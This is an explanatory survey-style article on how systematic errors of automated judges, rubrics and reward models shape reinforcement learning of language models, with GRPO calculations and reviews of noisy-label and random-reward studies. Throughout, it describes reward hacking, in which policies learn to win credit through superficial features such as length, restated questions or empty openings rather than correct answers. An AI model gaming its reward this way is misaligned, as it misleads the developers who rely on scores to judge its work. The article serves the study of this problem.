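# Systematic errors of automated judges as reward signals in training language models

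## How an automated judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it after the first long phase of training on text, mostly to make the models better at solving problems and more useful to users. People cannot supply the scores fast enough. For example, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on 12,519 medical prompts, with sixteen answers per prompt and five passes through the set. This produced about a million answers, each of which needed a grade on several criteria.

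An automated judge is any program whose verdict serves as the reward in training, and the model being trained is called the policy. Judges make mistakes, and training reinforces the answers they credit whether or not the credit is deserved. The most harmful mistakes are systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or answer, such as its length or wording, because training can then push the policy towards answers with that property.

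### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. For every prompt, the policy writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. The judge scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely. The next step starts from the changed policy.

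An answer's advantage measures how far it sits above or below that average. A common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model of about the policy's own size to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

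Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In GRPO, an answer's score matters only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point to explain why GRPO needs so many answers per prompt. In the usual version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, even in steps that were wrong, because the reward is one number for the whole text and doesn't show which sentence earned it. Most set-ups add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities drift from those of a reference model (usually the policy before this training). This limits how far training can over-optimise the judge's score.

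Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. The judge should give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, but it slips once and credits a wrong answer too. Three answers now have reward 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.484. Each credited answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. The two correct answers get that and so does the wrong one. The other five get about −0.77. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Code that divides by one fewer gives +1.21, and the three still tie.)

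With a faultless judge, the two correct answers would have received +1.73 each and the wrong one −0.58. The error therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer instead of away from it, and weakens the push towards the correct ones. The opposite error does less harm. If the judge rejects one of the two correct answers and makes no other error, the other correct answer rises to +2.65 and the rejected one falls to −0.38. This loses some of the signal, but the only answer reinforced is still a correct one.

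A judge's mistaken credit does more harm on hard prompts. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a faultless judge gives eight zeros, and the model learns nothing from the group because equal rewards make every advantage zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes. But if the judge mistakenly credits one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice as large as in the first example, and the group has no correct answer to compete with it. The advantage is this large because dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division, but the wrong answer would still get a higher advantage than the other seven. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts.

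### Three families of judge

A rule-based checker applies a fixed test. In mathematics it extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that made this approach popular, describes two equally weighted rules, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. The DeepSeek team did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they could be exploited in large training runs. Fixed rules also have faults. A checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", in an example from Gupta and Joshi.

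Developers train a reward model to score answers, usually on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. This works in any subject where people can state a preference, but it requires many comparisons, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that such models overfit to superficial features like length and formatting. Developers may also train one policy on rule-based rewards and a reward model in turn. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1 went through a stage with only rule-based rewards, and its developers added a reward model for helpfulness and safety later, once the model's reasoning was well established.

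The remaining family uses a general-purpose language model as the grader. A developer gives the model the question, the answer and some instructions, and uses its verdict as the reward. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes graders that pick the better of two answers, graders that score one answer on a scale, and graders that score one answer on a scale with a reference answer for comparison.

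Automated graders spread because many questions have no answer key. Wolfe gives the examples of creative writing and scientific reasoning, where a text can differ from any given reference and still be just as good. In medicine, exact matching can fail even when the answer is a number. One item in the training data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic) should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. A checker that searched for "150" would pass an answer that gave no reason for stopping there, and it might fail a sensible answer that gave a range.

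### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits such a judgment into a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces grading by explicit written principles to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method with one fixed set of principles for all prompts. Gunjal and colleagues were later among the first to use a separate rubric for every prompt as the reward in reinforcement learning. Related work on checklists appeared at about the same time.

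In the experiment, a strong language model wrote each rubric with a reference answer in view. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, produced sixteen answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is largely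 free of this problem.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists, because a right-or-wrong reward does not assess the reasoning behind the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combines rubrics with right-or-wrong rewards. Shan and Shao list further methods for research agents, images and audio.

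Mahmoud and colleagues write explicit aggregation as follows. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Then

R = [ Σ wₖ gₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) over negative weights ] / Σ |wₖ| over all criteria

A criterion with negative weight describes a fault, such as wordiness. An answer without the fault receives the absolute value of that weight, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The grader must mark whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good, and the grading prompt includes several examples to show this. All the weights were positive in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on.

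The bicarbonate question has a rubric with seven criteria, and two hypothetical answers show how the sum works. The first applies the formula, restates the patient's values, notes that such a large base deficit means severe acidosis and calls for care, and then recommends the full 780 mEq without mentioning overcorrection. The second, only two sentences long, recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours and explains that a partial correction is enough at first because overcorrection is dangerous.

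| Criterion, in short | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | not met |
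| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | met | not met |
| Fault: full dose with no mention of overcorrection | −1 | present | absent |
| Reward | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The dangerous answer and the safe one get the same score, even though the grader has made no mistake. The criterion about showing the steps has two parts, the calculation and the lower dose after it. The dangerous answer gives the full dose, so it meets only the first part. A slightly lax grader that credits it anyway raises its score to 13/23, or 0.57.

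The scores depend heavily on the weights. For explicit aggregation in their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults, which they reworded so that avoiding the fault earned credit. With the new weights, the safe answer leads 0.49 to 0.38, but the lax grader's single mistake still puts the dangerous answer ahead, 0.51 to 0.49.

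### Errors of the judge and errors of the rubric

The intended reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of an answer's quality. The training reward is the score the judge gives. A false positive is undeserved credit, either for a whole answer or for one criterion, as when a lax grader gives credit for a requirement that is only half met. A false negative is a failure to give deserved credit, as when a checker rejects a correct answer of "0.5".

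Gupta and Joshi write r* for the intended reward and r̃ for the training reward. The false-positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the share of undeserving answers that get credit, and the false-negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1). Published error figures are not always defined this way. For GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with stronger judges, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts, and the false-positive rate among criteria that deserved no credit must be higher than 10.3%.

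Measuring a judge's errors requires some stand-in for the intended reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on deliberately faulty checkers, with sums of decimal numbers as the task so that the true score is known at every step. Medicine has no exact checker, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to grade answers for evaluation, but never for training. They treat the panel as a better judge, not as the truth, although its members agree with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on comparable tasks. Even in mathematics, the designer has to choose what to reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

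The tie in the table is a different kind of fault, because the grader applied every criterion correctly. It is a specification error, a fault in the rubric or reward rule that remains even if the judge applies it perfectly. A common form is a rubric that lists many things an answer should contain and few that it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues separate judge errors from specification errors with two comparisons. First, they keep the rubric fixed and compare the training judge with the panel, so that any gap comes from the judge. Then they have strong judges compare the same answers twice, once using the rubric and once without it. If those judges prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric is probably at fault. The distinction matters because, as Gupta and Joshi stress, a better judge fixes only the judge's own errors.

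Both faults can lead to reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the intended reward stalls or falls. The term refers to a pattern over the course of training, not a single wrong verdict. One wrongly rewarded answer among a million barely changes the policy. The two rewards diverge only if the policy keeps producing the kind of answer that the judge wrongly rewards, and the judge keeps rewarding it.

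## Random errors and systematic errors

A policy can learn to produce wrongly rewarded answers only if those answers have something in common. Egashira and colleagues build their definitions of random and systematic errors on this point. As before, r* is the intended reward and r̃ the training reward, and both are either 0 or 1. An error is random if its chance depends on r* and on nothing else about the question x or the answer y:

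P(r̃ ≠ r* | x, y) = ρ+ for every wrong answer and ρ− for every correct one

An error is systematic if its probability also varies with some other property of the question or answer, such as the presence of a keyword or how close a wrong number is to the right one.

Random errors can have different false positive and false negative rates. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones makes only random errors if chance alone determines which answers it misjudges. The policy can then raise its chance of reward only by answering correctly more often, so both rates stay constant during training. With systematic errors, the rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

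### Hard cases

A systematic false positive becomes exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a checker that strips commas before comparing numbers will read "1,5", meant as two solutions, as 15. If the answer key says 15, the checker will accept this wrong answer every time. The error is systematic because it depends entirely on the answer, but it does almost no harm if the policy writes such an answer once in a hundred thousand attempts.

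Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every mistake a fixed checker makes is systematic. Such a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so its chance of error on that answer is either 0 or 1, and can't be 10% on every answer. Its mistakes can still act like random ones if they are too scattered for the policy to learn any pattern that predicts them.

A wrong answer key is a harder case. If the key lists 12 when the correct answer is 15, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts every "12". The error depends on both the question and the answer, so it is systematic. It is also a specification error, since the checker correctly compares answers with the key it has. The harm depends on where the 12 came from. If it is a typo, the policy will rarely write it, and the question will mostly yield no reward. But if 12 is a mistake the policy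 often makes, training makes that mistake more common.

A language model grader that picks its words partly by chance (at a "temperature" above zero) may pass an answer on one reading and fail it on the next. Its errors can still be systematic, because the definition concerns the probability of a mistake. If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers that sound hesitant and 40% of wrong answers that sound confident, the error is systematic even though each verdict depends partly on chance. Grading every answer twenty times and averaging the results would remove most of the effect of chance but leave the gap between 10% and 40%.

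### Why random errors mostly slow learning

With random errors, a wrong answer earns a reward of 1 with probability ρ+ and a correct answer with probability 1 − ρ−. Gupta and Joshi cover both cases with one formula:

expected training reward = ρ+ + J·r*, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J is Youden's index, a statistic that measures how much more often a judge credits correct answers than wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share s of the group is correct, that mean is on average ρ+ + J·s, and the subtraction gives

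(ρ+ + J·r*) − (ρ+ + J·s) = J·(r* − s)

A faultless judge would give r* − s. The imperfect judge multiplies this true signal by J, and the false-positive rate no longer appears as a separate term. For the judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J = 0.7. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so a policy that is right half the time has a mean reward of 0.45. After the mean is subtracted, correct answers average +0.35 and wrong ones −0.35, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. Gupta and Joshi note that the result is exact when training subtracts only the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor.

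Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and follow p, the probability that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest version, with many samples and small steps, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the training reward. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over.

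| Chance of credit for a wrong answer (ρ+) | Chance of credit for a correct answer (1 − ρ−) | J | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Wrong answers die out |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Wrong answers die out, slowly |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | No direction, only drift |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Wrong answers take over |

The judge in the second row credits most wrong answers and still teaches the policy something, because it credits correct answers more often.

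Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. They estimate that training needs about twice as many steps at J = 0.5, but their equation suggests that this is too optimistic for the later stages. If both error rates are 0.25, a policy that is wrong half the time learns at half the speed it would with a faultless judge. This ratio falls to about a third when the policy is wrong one time in ten, and to about a ninth when it is wrong one time in a hundred. Late in training, a faultless judge gives nearly every answer a 1, so the standard deviation σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. A judge that still rejects a quarter of the correct answers keeps σ large, so the signal is magnified less.

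Slower learning also lowers the final score if training stops on schedule. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, for two passes over a set of Python programming tasks while corrupting the test results at set rates. Learning turned into unlearning at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Random errors with the same J can therefore do different amounts of harm, and the equation suggests a reason. On hard tasks most answers are wrong, and a judge that often credits wrong answers makes the rewards vary more, which raises σ and slows learning. For a policy that is wrong 85% of the time, a false-positive rate of 0.6 with a false-negative rate of 0.1 slows learning by about a quarter compared with the same rates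 swapped.

Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can lower final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. The penalty doesn't shrink along with J, so the policy ends up closer to its starting point.

### Why the group mean does not remove systematic errors

Now suppose the judge favours some answers for a reason other than correctness. Let b(y) be the extra chance of credit that answer y gets for that reason. The expected training reward becomes ρ+ + J·r* + b(y), and subtracting the group's mean gives

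J·(r* − s) + (b(y) − b̄)

where b̄ is the average of b over the group. The subtraction removes only this average. Any answer with more than its group's share of b still gets a push upwards.

For example, take the judge with J = 0.7 and let b be 0.2 for answers that open by restating the question and 0 for all others. A group contains one answer of each kind:

| Answer | Expected reward | After subtracting the mean (0.55) |
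|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no restatement | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, with restatement | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Correct, no restatement | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| Correct, with restatement | 1.0 | +0.45 |

Being correct adds 0.7 to an answer's average reward, and restating the question adds 0.2. The policy will learn to do both, and the restating may look harmless as long as the policy can still improve at the task. On a prompt that is too hard for the policy, all four answers are wrong. If two of them restate the question, those two get +0.1 on average and the other two get −0.1, so training rewards only restating the question. With purely random errors, the expected push on every answer in that group would be zero.

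Longer training and larger groups of answers reduce the effect of random errors, because those errors cancel out. The systematic error b does not cancel out, and averaging over more answers makes b easier for the policy to learn.

Subtracting the group mean removes any systematic error that is the same for every answer to a question. If a judge is equally harsh on every answer to questions about contract law, for example, b is constant within each group and cancels. The error from a wrong answer key remains, because the key credits some answers to a question and rejects others.

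The J of a judge with systematic errors can also change during training. If the policy shifts towards wrong answers with a high b, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. Rad and colleagues allow for such changes and say that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A measurement of J before training may therefore be a poor guide to how training ends, as Egashira and colleagues confirmed in controlled runs.

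### How much error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report strong evidence of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and correct answers 0. The model began at about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Its score peaked at 75.85% with true rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the problems reversed. Training collapsed only when 50% were reversed, where J reaches zero.

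Reversing a whole question reverses the push exactly in GRPO, since the group keeps the same spread and every advantage changes sign. With 40% of questions reversed, six groups push the right way for every four that push the wrong way, which leaves a fifth of the original push. J is also 0.2. (Lv and colleagues used GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, for which this holds only roughly.)

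They reversed whole questions because they expected scattered errors on single answers to do less harm. A study by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, found the opposite on programming tasks. Flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation result within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because a group of wrong answers with all its rewards flipped still provides no training signal, while a single flipped reward gives one wrong answer a large advantage. If the flips are random, their effects cancel out in the long run but still add noise to each training step.

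Lv and colleagues explain the tolerance by arguing that many wrong answers contain sound reasoning worth reinforcing. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the use of 40 phrases, such as "first I need to" and "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then got worse. It kept revisiting its own reasoning, sometimes after finding the correct answer, until it hit the length limit without giving a final answer. This reward consists only of b(y), and it worked as a proxy for good reasoning only for a while.

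The same study found that training tolerated errors less well when they came from real reward models. On open-ended requests, a policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over one trained with a 75% accurate reward model. At 65% accuracy, the gap was 25%. These errors are unlikely to be random. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that clustered around the middle, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gap comes from errors alone.

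Tolerance also depends heavily on the policy. In the maths experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated 40% reversed questions, though it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% reversed. J is 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. Sampling noise may also have contributed, because the theory describes an average over many samples and Lv and colleagues drew only four answers per question. A lower J weakens the signal without reducing this noise, and a model that is rarely right has little signal to start with. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the flip rate. Part of that range may come from the set-up, which left out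 a safeguard called clipping. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### When the wrong labels are the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are the wrong model of error, because most checkers in mathematics apply fixed rules and wrong labels tend to depend on the question. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answer keys taken from mistakes the model had made before this training.

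They first had to clean the supposedly wrong labels they took from an earlier study, because 8 of the 20 they inspected were correct. Some questions had more than one valid answer, and the checker had missed some equivalent forms. They removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

A model trained only on these labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang saw no improvement after three passes through the data, so further training didn't close the gap.

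The proposed cause is a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong labels match what the model already tends to write, so it earns reward easily (149% more on average) and explores less. When given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

J measures how misleading such a label is. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives the same wrong answer as the key 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts four in seven of the wrong ones, so J is 0 − 0.57 = −0.57. A model trained with such labels on every question still did better on single attempts than the untrained model, although the labels ought to have made it steadily worse. The most plausible reason is that the model carries habits such as finishing the solution and boxing the result from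 one question to the next, but not specific wrong answers. That would also explain why wrong labels did about as well as a reward for boxing an answer.

Random labels did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used arbitrary whole numbers as answer keys, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A random number rarely matches any answer, and when it does, training reinforces only a lucky guess.

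Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error reconciles most of the studies that find imperfect judges good enough with those that find noisy data destructive. The type of error explains much of the disagreement, since random errors leave the direction of learning intact and labels drawn from the model's own mistakes reverse it on the affected questions. But it doesn't explain why Llama collapsed under random errors, or why flipping single answers does more harm than flipping whole groups.

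The two studies also measured similar losses, although they reached different conclusions. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when they reversed the reward for 40% of questions, and Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 when they made half of the labels wrong. The studies used different models and algorithms, so the match may be a coincidence. They also judged the loss by different standards. Lv and colleagues compared it with a 67-point gain by a model that started at 5%, which makes it look small. Zhu and Kang compared their result with what clean data would have achieved, which is more useful to a developer who could pay for better labels.

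### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Correct and wrong answers are then equally likely to be rewarded, so J is zero and the policy should drift without direction. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

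Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Once the probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, further pushes in the same direction have no effect. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 applies. A token with probability 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.08 and 0.12. Random pushes up and down should cancel out, but for likely tokens clipping blocks only the downward ones, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.

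Rad and colleagues calculated that clipping doesn't change the main direction of learning when steps are small. This doesn't contradict Shao and colleagues, because at J = 0 there is no main direction, and only the small effects left out of the calculation remain.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is correct more often when it writes Python code, so amplifying this habit can raise its score. It wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, in each of three ways, the gain from random rewards did not reappear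 over 650 steps. This is good evidence for their explanation that clipping caused the gain, but runs without clipping varied a lot and some improved by chance.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen some of the test material. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from similar training and test problems in MATH. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths contest. On the 2025 edition, which the model could not have seen, rewards other than the true one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its choices), which can leave the policy confident in a poor solution.

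The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a model is first tested with an awkward prompt or the wrong settings, part of its later gain only makes up for that poor setup. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts and that even meaningless filler text can raise its initial score considerably.

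The effect may not be limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models on random rewards, with strings of random tokens in place of questions. An OLMo-2 model's results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the outcome to the starting model, the information in the prompt and what further training can reach from that starting point.

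These explanations are compatible, since clipping could cause the model's behavior to change while its existing habits determine whether the change helps. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In a February 2026 revision, they made clipping their main explanation and said that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

The dispute affects the evidence on tolerance, because a model that improves without any information in its rewards will also appear to tolerate errors. This objection does little to weaken Lv and colleagues' main result. They used the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B, and training collapsed when the rewards were reversed for half of the questions and so carried no information. The gain with 40% reversed must therefore have depended on the information left in the rewards. Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the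 model that improves even with random rewards, so their noisy runs may owe part of their accuracy to something other than the labels.

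## Why judges' errors follow patterns

Most of the measured errors don't look random. Each kind of judge tends towards one type of mistake, and judges from competing companies often misjudge the same answers in the same way. The evidence on how well training tolerates errors would be reassuring if judges erred at random, because random errors mostly slow learning.

### How often judges err, and in which direction

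Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly reject good answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognise only 86 to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions they recognise 35 to 58%, probably because a correct answer can take many more forms there. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. (This is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't a false-negative rate.)

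Unlike rule-based checkers, language models that grade answers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

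Both families have exceptions. Programming tests are fixed rules, yet they tend to accept wrong programs because a handful of tests covers only part of what a program should do. Measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. A learned judge can be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, not on its family. A checker that requires one exact form will reject valid variants, and one that checks only a few properties will accept answers that are wrong in other ways.

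Mahmoud and colleagues report the most detailed figures for rubrics. They compared candidate judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of their reference panel. The judges graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
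| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All the candidates, including three that the table leaves out, made more false positives than false negatives in both subjects. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, showed the opposite pattern when measured against the other two members, wrongly rejecting 3.5% of medical criteria and wrongly crediting 1.0%.

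Because these percentages are shares of all verdicts, they make some judges look more lenient than they are. Suppose that 30% of the criteria deserved credit, roughly what the untrained policy achieved in another part of the study. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's false positives are 10.3% of all verdicts. Dividing that by the 70% of criteria that deserved no credit gives a false-positive rate of 15%. Its false negatives are 6.8% of all verdicts, and dividing that by the other 30% gives a false-negative rate of 23%. On this assumption, the judge is harsh in medicine but still lenient in science, where its false-positive rate is 28% and its false-negative rate is 15%. Its false positives in medicine still outnumber its false negatives because most criteria deserve no credit. About 31% of the credit it gives there would be undeserved, compared with 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

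A judge is a fixed function of the text, so it should make similar errors on similar answers. It relies on signs of quality that are easier to check than quality itself, and it inherits consistent biases from its training data and from the people who rated that data. Different judges share these faults. Training then selects the answers that the judge overrates. A lean in one direction isn't enough to show that errors are systematic, since random errors can also be more common in one direction.

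### Similar answers, similar errors

Even if a judge is a fixed function, its mistakes can be too scattered for a policy to learn. For a policy to learn them, the judge must also respond in similar ways to similar texts.

A person who knew a rule-based checker's rules could predict its errors. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an audit that tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Another checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or larger.

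Errors also cluster by question. One study measured how much a checker's failures coincided across eight answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always). The result was 0.53, though the question's difficulty, which all eight answers share, may explain part of it. In another study, a language model judging without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

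Cai and colleagues nonetheless assume random errors in their method for correcting rewards, because this makes the correction simple to calculate. They acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, for example when a stock phrase makes a false positive more likely. In such cases, they treat their error rates as averages.

### Cheap signs of quality

Some language models accept answers with no content. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B gave credit to answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Such an opening often comes before a worked solution, so it is a sign of quality, but anyone can write one without solving the problem.

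Less extreme signs also mislead judges. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, favouring pairs where the worse answer had a superficial advantage, such as being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Guessing would pick the better answer in 50% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini picked it in 40.2%, and three conventional reward models scored between 47% and 50%.

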